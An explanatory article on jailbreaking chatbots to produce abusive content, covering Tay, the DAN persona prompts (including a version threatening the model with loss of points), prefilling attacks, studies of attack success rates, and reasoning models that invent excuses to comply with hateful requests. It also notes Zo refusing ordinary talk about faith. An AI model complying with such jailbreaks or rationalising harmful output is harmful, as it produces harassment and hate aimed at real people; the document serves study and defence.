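# Jailbreaking generative AI to produce abusive content, and how platforms and schools respond

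## What jailbreaking for abusive content means

Chatbots and image generators produce new text or pictures on request. The companies behind the best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, train them to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets such a system to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The word comes from computer security, where it meant removing limits that a manufacturer had built into a device. iPhone owners made it popular when they wanted to run software that Apple had not approved. Jailbreaking a phone takes special tools, but a chatbot can usually be jailbroken just by typing, so people with no technical training, including children, can do it.

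People jailbreak AI systems for various reasons, such as to get instructions for making weapons or to see the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. They also do it to produce abusive content: hatred aimed at groups, harassment and fake sexual images of real people, and material that glorifies violence or helps someone plan it.

Definitions of jailbreaking differ in how much intent they require. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, treats it as an attack by a user who intends to get round restrictions on the system's output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to bypass safeguards and produce harmful content. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) uses a broader definition that covers any attempt to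 overcome a system's built-in limits, including rephrasing a harmless question after a mistaken refusal. That is a reasonable way to count the behaviour, but the resulting total is weak evidence of malice.

### What a jailbreak is not

Someone who gets racist jokes from a system that was never trained to refuse them has not jailbroken it, because there was no safeguard to defeat. Retraining an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the underlying files for anyone to download and run, is a related case. Such a model may refuse abusive requests when it is released, but users can retrain it until it stops refusing. NIST classifies this separately from jailbreaking because the user changes the model itself rather than the wording of the request. Bengio and colleagues point out that no later fix reaches every copy, since the developer cannot recall files that people have already saved.

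Other tools are designed for abuse. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and Bengio and colleagues report that the vast majority of them explicitly target women. A pupil who uses one on a classmate's photograph doesn't have to jailbreak it, because it was built to make such images.

AI systems can also produce abuse nobody asked for. Bengio and colleagues distinguish misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, from malfunction, where the system itself behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. There is some experimental evidence of malfunction. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) examined 10,376 open-ended outputs from language models and found harmful content in 26.7% of them, including some replies to innocent-looking questions about subjects such as vaccines. Their test also included hostile inputs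 and counted misinformation as harm, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users encounter abuse they did not ask for.

Telling these cases apart requires seeing the whole conversation. If a screenshot shows only one hateful reply, the cause could be a jailbreak, a missing safeguard or a malfunction, and each needs a different fix.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

In the first stage of building a chatbot, called pretraining, the developer trains a model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, to predict which fragment comes next. This process doesn't separate decent text from vile text, so the model learns to continue a racist forum thread the same way it learns to continue a recipe.

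Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft used an AI classifier to sort pages from three web collections that developers commonly use for pretraining. Between 2.1% and 4.1% of the material was toxic, meaning that it promoted some kind of harm. A further 3.4% to 10.6% discussed harmful subjects without promoting them. The collections run to trillions of words and word fragments, so even these small shares amount to a very large volume of text.

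Developers filter some abusive material out of training data, but this has drawbacks. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites earlier research in which filtering one large collection coincided with a loss of words that name vulnerable groups, and other research in which models trained on filtered text became worse at recognising toxic language. The case for filtering images looks stronger. Bengio and colleagues call the removal of sexual images from training data an increasingly effective barrier against fake intimate images. They also report that in 2023 researchers discovered hundreds of child sexual abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train well-known image generators.

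Safety training comes next. This is the stage that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, and NIST sets out the usual sequence:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. People compare alternative answers and mark which is better. A second program learns from their choices how to score an answer.
3. The developer adjusts the model so that its answers earn higher scores.

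If the people comparing replies consistently prefer a polite "I can't help with that" to a page of slurs, the model becomes more likely to decline such requests. A reply that declines is called a refusal. Developers also collect known jailbreaks and train the model against them, and attackers then look for new ones. All this takes human labour. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the safety workers who search models for harmful behaviour often spend long periods with toxic or disturbing material.

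Safety training changes what a model tends to do, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned in pretraining. A jailbreak is a way of getting at what remains. One common type is the persona prompt, which asks the model to play a character supposedly free of the usual rules. The model's training to follow instructions and take on roles then conflicts with its training to refuse. Researchers have studied this conflict in experiments.

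Many companies add a content filter, a separate program that checks a user's input or the model's output and can block it. Some filters are themselves AI models. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists simpler methods, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against both accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. They use the term "defence-in-depth" for stacking several safeguards so that if one fails, another may still work. This depends on the safeguards failing separately, and NIST warns that a filter built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

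The outermost layer is enforcement of the company's usage rules on accounts. The company can act on a pattern of behaviour, including attempts that the model refused. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a process that starts when an automated system flags a message or account for a person to review. The reviewer reads the activity in context, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance, and may then dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer examination or find grounds for a ban. OpenAI can also close the person's other accounts, and users can appeal.

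### Where abuse begins

Sexual deepfakes, fabricated sexual images or videos of real people, are the best measured part of this subject, though the data are limited. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. In separate UK polling, 15% of adults said they had seen deepfake pornography. Neither figure separates images made with jailbroken systems from those made with nudify apps or unguarded models. Bengio and colleagues also describe fake content made to ruin a reputation, extort money or cause a victim psychological harm, and they note that the victims of this last kind are often children.

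With text, the difficulty is that people with legitimate purposes use the same words as harassers. A history teacher may want a passage of Nazi propaganda for pupils to analyze. A satirist mocking a bigot has to write the bigot's lines, and a moderator who wants help sorting hateful posts has to paste them in.

Mendu and colleagues measured how hard it is for software to tell such uses apart. Two experienced reviewers labelled 491 web pages, discussing those they disagreed on, and the researchers tested a classifier built on OpenAI's GPT-4o against the labels. When the classifier marked a page as promoting hate or violence, it was right 73% of the time, and it caught 61% of the pages that did so. For sexual content the figures were 89% and 87%. News reports caused much of the difficulty with hate, because a page reporting a hateful statement looks a lot like a page making one. GPT-4o dates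 from 2024, and newer models may well do better. But a chatbot often has less context than a web page provides, with only a sentence or two and the user's own account of what the answer is for.

OpenAI has tried to write the distinction down in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the February 2025 version, as the commentator thezvi summarised it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models were to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups and give no help to violent extremism. They could produce erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. They could also transform much of the sensitive material that a user supplied, so a moderator could have hateful posts translated, but this exception did not cover sexual content involving minors. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it meant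 the document to cover every reason for a refusal and also committed itself to intellectual freedom, two aims that both bear on the requests that are hardest to judge.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* reports that users try to coax the company's models into writing stories that place minors in sexual or abusive situations, and that the company bans the accounts responsible. One respondent to Grosse and Ebert's survey also wanted fiction, but had bypassed a chatbot's refusal to describe a gory scene for a book. A company can forbid sexual stories about children outright and lose nothing of value, but it can't forbid violence the same way without refusing to help with most crime novels.

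### Why people do it

Grosse and Ebert provide the most useful data on motive. In the summer of 2024 they screened a broadly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults and questioned 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter of these regular users (231) had deliberately tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused, roughly half of them more than once. Their reasons split almost evenly between entertainment (121), exploring the system's limits (129) and wanting specific information (120), and some gave more than one reason. Men were over-represented. The researchers suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking".

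Their finding is a reason to be cautious about treating a jailbreak attempt as a sign of danger, but it has limits. The questionnaire listed only those three motives, with space to add others, and few people volunteer in a survey that they wanted to torment a colleague. The finding also doesn't show what sort of content people wanted, and the researchers surveyed nobody under 18.

The evidence for the darker motives is of a different kind. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) lists hate speech, misinformation and fraud among the purposes of jailbreaks, but doesn't measure how common they are. Bengio and colleagues document harassment and blackmail with AI-made images, and cite research on political actors who may use AI to spread extremist views. Planning for real violence is presumably much rarer than any of these, but OpenAI's reviewers look for it when they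 assess whether a user may carry out an attack.

Status within a group is harder to pin down. Schools have told researchers about pupils who make fake nudes of classmates and share them, which suggests that an audience is part of the appeal. The same image can be part of a joke among friends or a campaign against one girl, and the person pictured is harmed in both cases.

Both the victims and the perpetrators can be minors. According to Bengio and colleagues, reports of children using AI to abuse their peers are rising and the victims are mostly girls, but nobody knows how common it is. Part of the evidence is a study of just 17 American educators, and many cases probably stay hidden because of shame. Bengio and colleagues also define a sexually explicit fake of a 14-year-old as child sexual abuse material, whoever made it. A school may find that another 14-year-old made it, and that student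 may need protection as well as punishment. Labelling the picture as fake does not undo the harm to the child it shows.

### Where someone can step in

A 15-year-old might use a school laptop to ask a chatbot for a stream of degrading messages about a classmate. The model may refuse. If a persona prompt gets around the refusal, a content filter may still block the reply. If the filter also fails, the chatbot's company may flag the account, review it and close it. The company is responsible for all these steps. It has the conversation but may not know that the user is a child or that the classmate is a real person.

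The adults nearby know much more about the people involved and usually less about the chat. Monitoring software on the laptop may alert the school, whose staff know both pupils and can talk to them the same day. A parent may find the conversation or hear about it from the school. The police may learn about it through a complaint by the victim's family or through a referral (a platform's report of a user to the police or another authority). OpenAI says it contacts law enforcement when it judges that appropriate. It reports users in cases of apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

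If the same pupil uses a nudify app, or a model downloaded to a home computer, there may be no refusal, no filter and no account to close. Parents, the school and the police are then left to respond, and they will often find out only once the pictures are being shared.

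## Tay in 2016 and the first ChatGPT jailbreaks

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 with few of these safeguards, and users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages within hours. ChatGPT had been trained to refuse such requests when it was released in November 2022, but before the end of the year users had found prompts that got around its refusals and produced racist text.

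### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay to the public on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in "conversational understanding". According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), the engineers trained it on anonymised public data and material written by professional comedians, and gave it the slang of a teenage girl. They intended it to learn more language from the people who talked to it.

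For the first few hours, Tay traded harmless jokes. Then someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board popular with trolls, posted a link to the account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. This took little skill, because Tay had a "repeat after me" function and would post more or less anything a user typed next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to get an antisemitic remark from Tay in ordinary conversation. Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues, so the user got the remark through the repeat function instead.

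A large part of Tay's reputation rests on posts of this kind. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) drew on a search through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and reported that many of the nastiest copied users. Because the words were the users' own, those tweets are evidence about the users and a badly chosen feature, but not evidence of what the program had learned.

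Tay also produced offensive posts that nobody had dictated. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". JTA's *Microsoft pulls tweeting robot after it expresses admiration for Hitler* (2016) reports that Tay answered "It was made up" when another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened. Tay's posts showed no consistent outlook. The Verge found that it called feminism a "cancer" and also wrote "i love feminism now" within 15 hours.

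The source of these replies is less certain than most retellings suggest. IEEE Spectrum concluded that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and then used it unprompted. A case study on PromptRiskDB, reproduced from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, similarly describes attackers skewing the data that Tay learned from. Security researchers call this data poisoning, which is different from a jailbreak. This explanation is probably right for at least some of the posts. But outsiders had only the tweets to go on, and Microsoft had originally built Tay from public data, where Holocaust denial was also available.

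Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting the worst tweets and also seem to have adjusted some of Tay's replies by hand. Users had coaxed Tay into approving of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry, but The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) noted that Tay later began answering questions about it with near-identical messages of disapproval. Microsoft took the bot offline about 16 hours after launch.

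Microsoft's explanation shifted slightly over the next two days. It first described the bad replies as a product of Tay's learning, "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". In a later statement, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions and attributed the failure to a "critical oversight". The Washington Post pointed out that Lee did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked.

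The attack was real, but that doesn't explain why attacking Tay was so easy. Tay had some safeguards. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014, and sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News about some filters for vulgarity. Neither these nor any other safeguards stopped Tay from denying the Holocaust. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay insulted at another user's prompting, wrote that designers who don't ask how a product could be used to hurt someone have failed. That criticism seems fair, because a function that publishes any sentence on request was bound to publish abuse on a site already full of it.

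The exchange in which Tay first declined to comment comes close to a jailbreak, since the user got round a refusal of sorts. Most of the rest doesn't qualify, because there was no safeguard to get round. Microsoft made Tay's successor, Zo, which was active from 2016 to 2019, much more restrictive. Zo shut down conversations about politics and religion, and left the chat if a user kept pressing. That protected Microsoft from a repeat of Tay, but it meant Zo treated users who wanted to talk about their own faith the same way as trolls. In 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also posted hateful content on the same site as Tay.

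### Racist stories on request

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It replied to each user privately, and a troll in one conversation could not directly change what it wrote in the next. It also had safety training and a content filter. OpenAI warned in its launch announcement that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that the filter would miss some unsafe content and wrongly catch some safe content.

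Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a journalist asked it for a racist story and it politely refused, according to the New Statesman's *ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem* (2022). The journalist then told it to play a magazine contributor with racist views and write an article about Barack Obama. ChatGPT produced six paragraphs, some openly racist and some relying on insinuation. It also wrote a defence of the Nuremberg Laws in the voice of a Nazi.

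The second request asked for racist text as openly as the first, and ChatGPT still treated it as a writing assignment. Kanta Dihal, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, told the magazine that the bot had no fundamental beliefs and reproduced the kind of text it had found online. A novelist might have a decent reason to ask for such a piece, but the Obama article would read the same on a racist website as in a novel. The test is limited evidence, since one journalist tried a handful of requests and nobody counted how often ChatGPT refused similar ones.

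### DAN

A 22-year-old college student who gave only the name Walker wrote the best-known persona prompt, which appeared on Reddit that December. It told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", an AI that no longer had to follow its makers' rules. ChatGPT ordinarily avoided giving an opinion of Hitler. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), as DAN it called its thoughts on him "complex and multifaceted" and described him as a product of his time.

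Walker told Getahun (2023) in *Breaking ChatGPT* that the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing. Other users were making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT, but Walker wanted a neutral one. This was partly because the restrictions also seemed to block content that should have been allowed.

Within days some users found that the DAN prompt no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI had blocked it, but the company declined to comment, so outsiders could not confirm which change, if any, was responsible. According to an MIT Technology Review passage quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI's researchers had one chatbot attack another with text meant to make it misbehave, then added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data so that it would learn to ignore them.

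Users reworded DAN until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to pretend was often no longer enough. The fifth version, posted on 4 February, added a game in which the character lost points for refusing and would "cease to exist" at zero. The threat worked even though no user could carry it out. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that ChatGPT was predicting likely words, and a frightened, compliant reply is a likely response to a death threat. Researchers have since named the conflict behind persona prompts "competing objectives".

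Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* collected some of the output, including a list of words common in racist and homophobic arguments and a statement endorsing violence and discrimination against people because of their race, gender or sexual orientation. Two more versions of the prompt appeared on 7 February. But by then, when Vice's reporters got ChatGPT into the DAN role and asked for the worst word it knew, it declined "even as DAN". Because people post screenshots of the attempts that succeed, such collections are a poor guide to how reliably any version worked.

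The makers' motives fit the survey of British users described earlier. The fifth version's creator told Getahun it was a fun task and a chance to see how popular the post would be compared with other people's. The sixth version's creator told Vice that ChatGPT had political biases and that DAN exposed them. We can't infer much from these motives about the people who copied the prompts. A prompt written for fun works just as well for someone who wants to harass a classmate, and that person can use it without spending an hour and a half on testing.

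Sharing became more organised early in 2023, when Alex Albert, a computer science student, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit prompts and vote on how well they worked. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reported a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from the results, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept submitting prompts that broke its policies. Its newer model, GPT-4, had stronger restrictions, and one popular persona prompt worked on it only occasionally. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing AI systems, criticised how companies dealt with jailbreaks, telling Fortune (2023) it was "kind of a scattershot approach". She said that after a jailbreak went viral, somebody might or might not fix it, depending on how bad it was and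 how influential the person who found it was.

### Measuring the shared prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how well these prompts worked and how long they lasted, which couldn't be measured from screenshots. They gathered prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites. They identified 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' labels. To check those labels, three people independently judged a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

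Of the 803 accounts that had posted at least one jailbreak, 79% had done so only once, but 28 kept producing and refining prompts for more than 100 days. Jailbreaks had mainly come through Reddit and Discord, but from September 2023 most new ones appeared on prompt-sharing websites.

Shen and colleagues tested 13 kinds of content that OpenAI's rules restricted, including hate speech and pornography, but left out child sexual abuse. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each and combined every question with 55 jailbreak prompts, five from each of the 11 largest families of similar prompts. They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts, which they ran on six models. An attempt counted as successful only if the model answered the question. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the rates for the hate speech questions were as follows.

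| Model and developer | Question asked plainly | Average across jailbreak prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI | 13% | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | 24% | 51% | 100% |
| PaLM 2, Google | 23% | 40% | 87% |
| ChatGLM, Zhipu AI | 37% | 54% | 95% |
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 33% | 57% | 95% |
| Dolly, Databricks | 89% | 91% | 96% |

Dolly resembles Tay in this respect. Its developer had not given it the safety training described earlier, so it answered almost everything and jailbreaks made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused most questions asked without a jailbreak, but a typical jailbreak prompt from Reddit or Discord got them to answer a large share of the questions they had refused.

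The hate speech figures are more useful here than the study's overall averages, which also cover legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying. OpenAI's rules restricted those uses at the time, but few people would call them abuse, and GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak. The last column also needs care because it shows the best of 55 prompts, chosen after testing. A casual user wouldn't know which one that was, although a website with voting could help them find it. Some of the prompts were bad. PaLM 2 answered 69% of the pornography questions when Shen and colleagues asked them plainly, but 45% on average with a jailbreak attached.

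Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked that whole time. To study how long prompts kept working, Shen and colleagues ran the 55 prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, using all 13 kinds of question.

The average success rate of these publicly available prompts was 69% on the March 2023 version and 67% on the June version. Most of them stopped working on the November version, where the average fell to 10% and the most effective prompt dropped from nearly 100% to 48%.

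The November version refused even to add one and one when the request was placed inside one of the blocked prompts, though its answers to forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak had hardly changed. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreak prompts themselves. If so, OpenAI had found a way to detect the prompts without making the model any better at judging the requests inside them. That would also explain why rewording the prompts restored much of their effect, bringing the most effective one back to a success rate of as much as 86%.

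Shen and colleagues tested three separate content filters. The best, OpenAI's own moderation tool, lowered the average success rate of jailbreak prompts on hate speech questions only from 59% to 44%. It did better against the most effective prompt, cutting the rate by 47 percentage points. To illustrate what such filters may miss, Shen and colleagues gave an example in which a model suggested slurs that the user could add to hateful text but didn't write the text itself.

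All this describes software from 2023. The original DAN family had stopped spreading by late that year, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to repeated fixes by OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 in ChatGPT.

### The British test of 2024

The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested five publicly available models in April 2024. It published the results in May, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul, and referred to the models only by colour names. The part on safeguards covers four of the five.

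The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* describes how researchers first asked the models harmful questions plainly, then repeated them using an attack. They prepared one attack for each model, refined it on a small set of questions and measured it on different ones. The attacks were fairly basic, either putting the question into a ready-made template or rewriting it in a few steps that could be automated. Some questions were private to the institute and others came from a public collection. According to a news report on Nordot, the requests included an article suggesting that the Holocaust never happened and a sexist email about a female colleague.

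Without the attack, most models answered few of the questions, though one answered up to 28% of the private set. With the attack, every model answered almost every question at least once in five tries. The researchers found no substantial drop in the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so a jailbroken model could presumably still write a competent sexist email.

Counting the best of five tries favours the attacker, but it's reasonable because a real user who gets a refusal can try again. The test didn't measure how an untrained teenager would have fared, because specialists wrote the attacks. They also sent the attacks through the developer interface, so the results don't reflect the account reviews and bans that a persistent user of a chatbot app might face. The institute gave no separate figure for hateful requests.

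Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these success rates shouldn't be read as describing a chatbot in use in December 2026. The favourable rating of content filters mentioned earlier dates from 2026, two years after this test. Newer safeguards don't reach every model, though. David Blunk, who wrote the third version of DAN, predicted to Getahun in early 2023 that open-source rivals to ChatGPT would come without restrictions. That was too sweeping, since Vicuna and ChatGLM, both released within weeks of the interview, refused most of the plain questions about hate speech. But copies of those models saved that spring haven't changed, so the prompts that worked on them in 2023 will still work.

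## Why safety training leaves gaps

In the British test of 2024, most of the models refused most harmful questions when researchers asked them plainly, but answered almost all of them under attack. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had already offered an explanation, arguing that safety training can fail in two ways, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

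### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

DAN and other persona prompts exploit a failure called competing objectives. They create a conflict between the model's training to refuse and its training to follow instructions or continue a text in a likely way, and the model complies. Suppose a library trains a chatbot to do what readers ask but never to give away the ending of a novel. A reader asks for a complete plot summary of a detective story for a quiz. A complete summary names the murderer, so the chatbot can't fully meet both goals, and its training doesn't settle which one takes priority.

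Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more than safety training does. Suppose all the library's examples of withholding an ending are in English. The model learned Welsh from the web, so it can understand a question in Welsh about who did it, but it has never seen an example of declining to answer in Welsh, so it may answer. Wei and colleagues found gaps of this kind with translated or encoded text and with unusual output formats.

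To test the two ideas, the researchers tried 30 methods, including a control that left the request unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They began with 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing, which the companies had presumably trained their models to refuse, and labelled the replies by hand. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The best single method, which combined several types of attack, got GPT-4 to answer 94%, and the best method for Claude got it to answer 84%. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. The three best methods did about as well on another 317 requests that the researchers hadn't looked at while designing the attacks.

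These figures count any reply that addressed the request, however poor it was. They also describe models from early 2023 and are now out of date. The more lasting evidence comes from pairs of attacks that differed in one respect. Wei and colleagues kept the form of an attack but removed the part meant to set the goals against each other. The success rate against GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% in one pair and from 25% to zero in another. The theory of competing objectives predicts such drops.

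Claude resisted role-play attacks but remained vulnerable to other types, which shows how narrow a fix can be. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role play, and four popular prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website almost never worked on it, although three of them worked on at least half of the requests with GPT-4. Claude even refused a harmless question placed inside a role-play prompt, much as the later version of GPT-3.5 refused to add one and one.

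A more capable model can also have gaps that a weaker one doesn't. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests written in a certain code, while GPT-4 understood them and answered about a third. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not be enough to close the gaps, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They could confirm their theory only indirectly, because outsiders can't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models.

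Researchers still use the theory. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses competing objectives to explain why excuses such as "for research" can work. It applies mismatched generalisation to combined attacks, with the hypothesis that a model may withstand several techniques separately but fail when they are combined. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, similarly notes that role play can still work, particularly alongside other techniques.

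### The first few words of a reply

Neither failure explains why a model that has started to answer a harmful request so rarely stops. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to safety training, which they found mainly changed the choice of the first few tokens in a reply.

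Researchers studied two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, in versions with and without safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama-2 began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but when the researchers made it begin its reply with a refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Gemma behaved much the same. The models had learned in pretraining that text beginning with an apology and a refusal seldom goes on to give instructions, so an opening phrase was enough to make a model without safety training look nearly safe.

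A little arithmetic shows why this is a weak form of protection. The probability of a whole harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token:

P(reply) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

In the extreme case, training pushes the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The product is 0, so the model passes any test that only asks it harmful questions. But if something else supplies the first token, the model is certain to produce the rest. Qi and colleagues found something close to this when they compared the trained and untrained models on harmful answers. The two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

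The usual training methods are likely to teach a model to refuse at the start of a reply, but not to stop partway through a harmful one. People who write example answers for a chatbot don't write replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so the model has no such examples to imitate. In a later stage, the developer scores the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, almost none of these replies start out harmful, so the scoring rarely teaches it to recover from a harmful start.

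When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 completed it harmfully 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens. A person using an ordinary chatbot app usually can't write the start of the model's reply. People who run an open-weight model can, and so could some developers who paid for access to commercial models at the time. Other attacks exploit the same weakness indirectly by making the model more likely to start its reply agreeably.

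Qi and colleagues added the missing examples to the training, teaching the model to break off a harmful answer midway. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came at once, and in the other half it came after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The training cut the rate of harmful completions from 42% to 3% when the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57% to 5% when it was given 40. On the same set of requests, the success rate of an attack that adds computer-optimised text to the request fell from 37% to 18%. The model did only slightly worse on a test of general helpfulness.

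That is a large gain from an easy change, but it was tested on only one small model. The comparison also included no persona prompts, and learning to stop midway may not help when the model has treated a racist article as a legitimate writing job from the start.

Later researchers have found other ways to make the effect of safety training reach further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that delivers the training in stages. The study measured how much training lowered the probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies. Across three models, the total reduction was about three times as large as with a standard method. It was still 2.7 times as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

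### Recognising harm and producing it anyway

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model partway through a harmful reply can have the information it needs to refuse, but does not normally act on it. Researchers took half-finished replies, inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and examined the model's internal activity at that point. Harmful and harmless replies were easy to tell apart there, and became easier to tell apart as the reply grew longer. The difference was much fainter in the ordinary text of the reply.

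Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often make these models by taking a chatbot that already refuses harmful requests and training it further on worked problems in mathematics, science or programming, with no safety material. Yong and Bach gave a range of open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, before and after such training. The share of harmful answers rose from under 5% to between 60% and 95%, though the threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low, at 2 on a five-point scale.

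The models' written reasoning shows part of the cause. When one model was asked how to build a website promoting white supremacy, it wrote that promoting hate was illegal in many places. It then suggested that the user might be curious, writing a story or studying extremism, though the user had said none of this, and gave an outline. People offer the same excuses when they present violent requests as fiction, but here the model supplied them itself. Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it leaves many of the failures unexplained.

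In more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way into complying like this, it had correctly identified the request as harmful. When asked separately to label the requests safe or unsafe, the models were right at least 95% of the time. To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone. The original sentences shifted the model's internal activity towards complying and away from treating the request as harmful, while the rewritten ones made almost no difference.

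To repair the problem, Yong and Bach retrained one model on its 1,000 science and technology problems plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety. The retrained model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. Excuses still appeared in about 37% of its safe replies, but it refused anyway. Fifty examples take a developer very little effort to add, so leaving them out is hard to defend. The result covers plain requests to fairly small models, so it doesn't show that 50 examples would stop a determined attacker.

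If recognising harm and refusing can be separate processes in a model, producing harmful text may be a third. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by deliberately damaging models. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The researchers estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers, excluded those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the largest contributors among the rest to zero. They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or some 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-parameter model.

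Harmful answers fell sharply under all eight types of jailbreak in the main tests. The damaged models often went back to refusing even when the researchers had supplied the start of a harmful reply. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models tended to produce gibberish, yet they could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. Parameters that the researchers had identified using only requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and adult content, so different kinds of harmful writing seem to rely on some of the same parameters.

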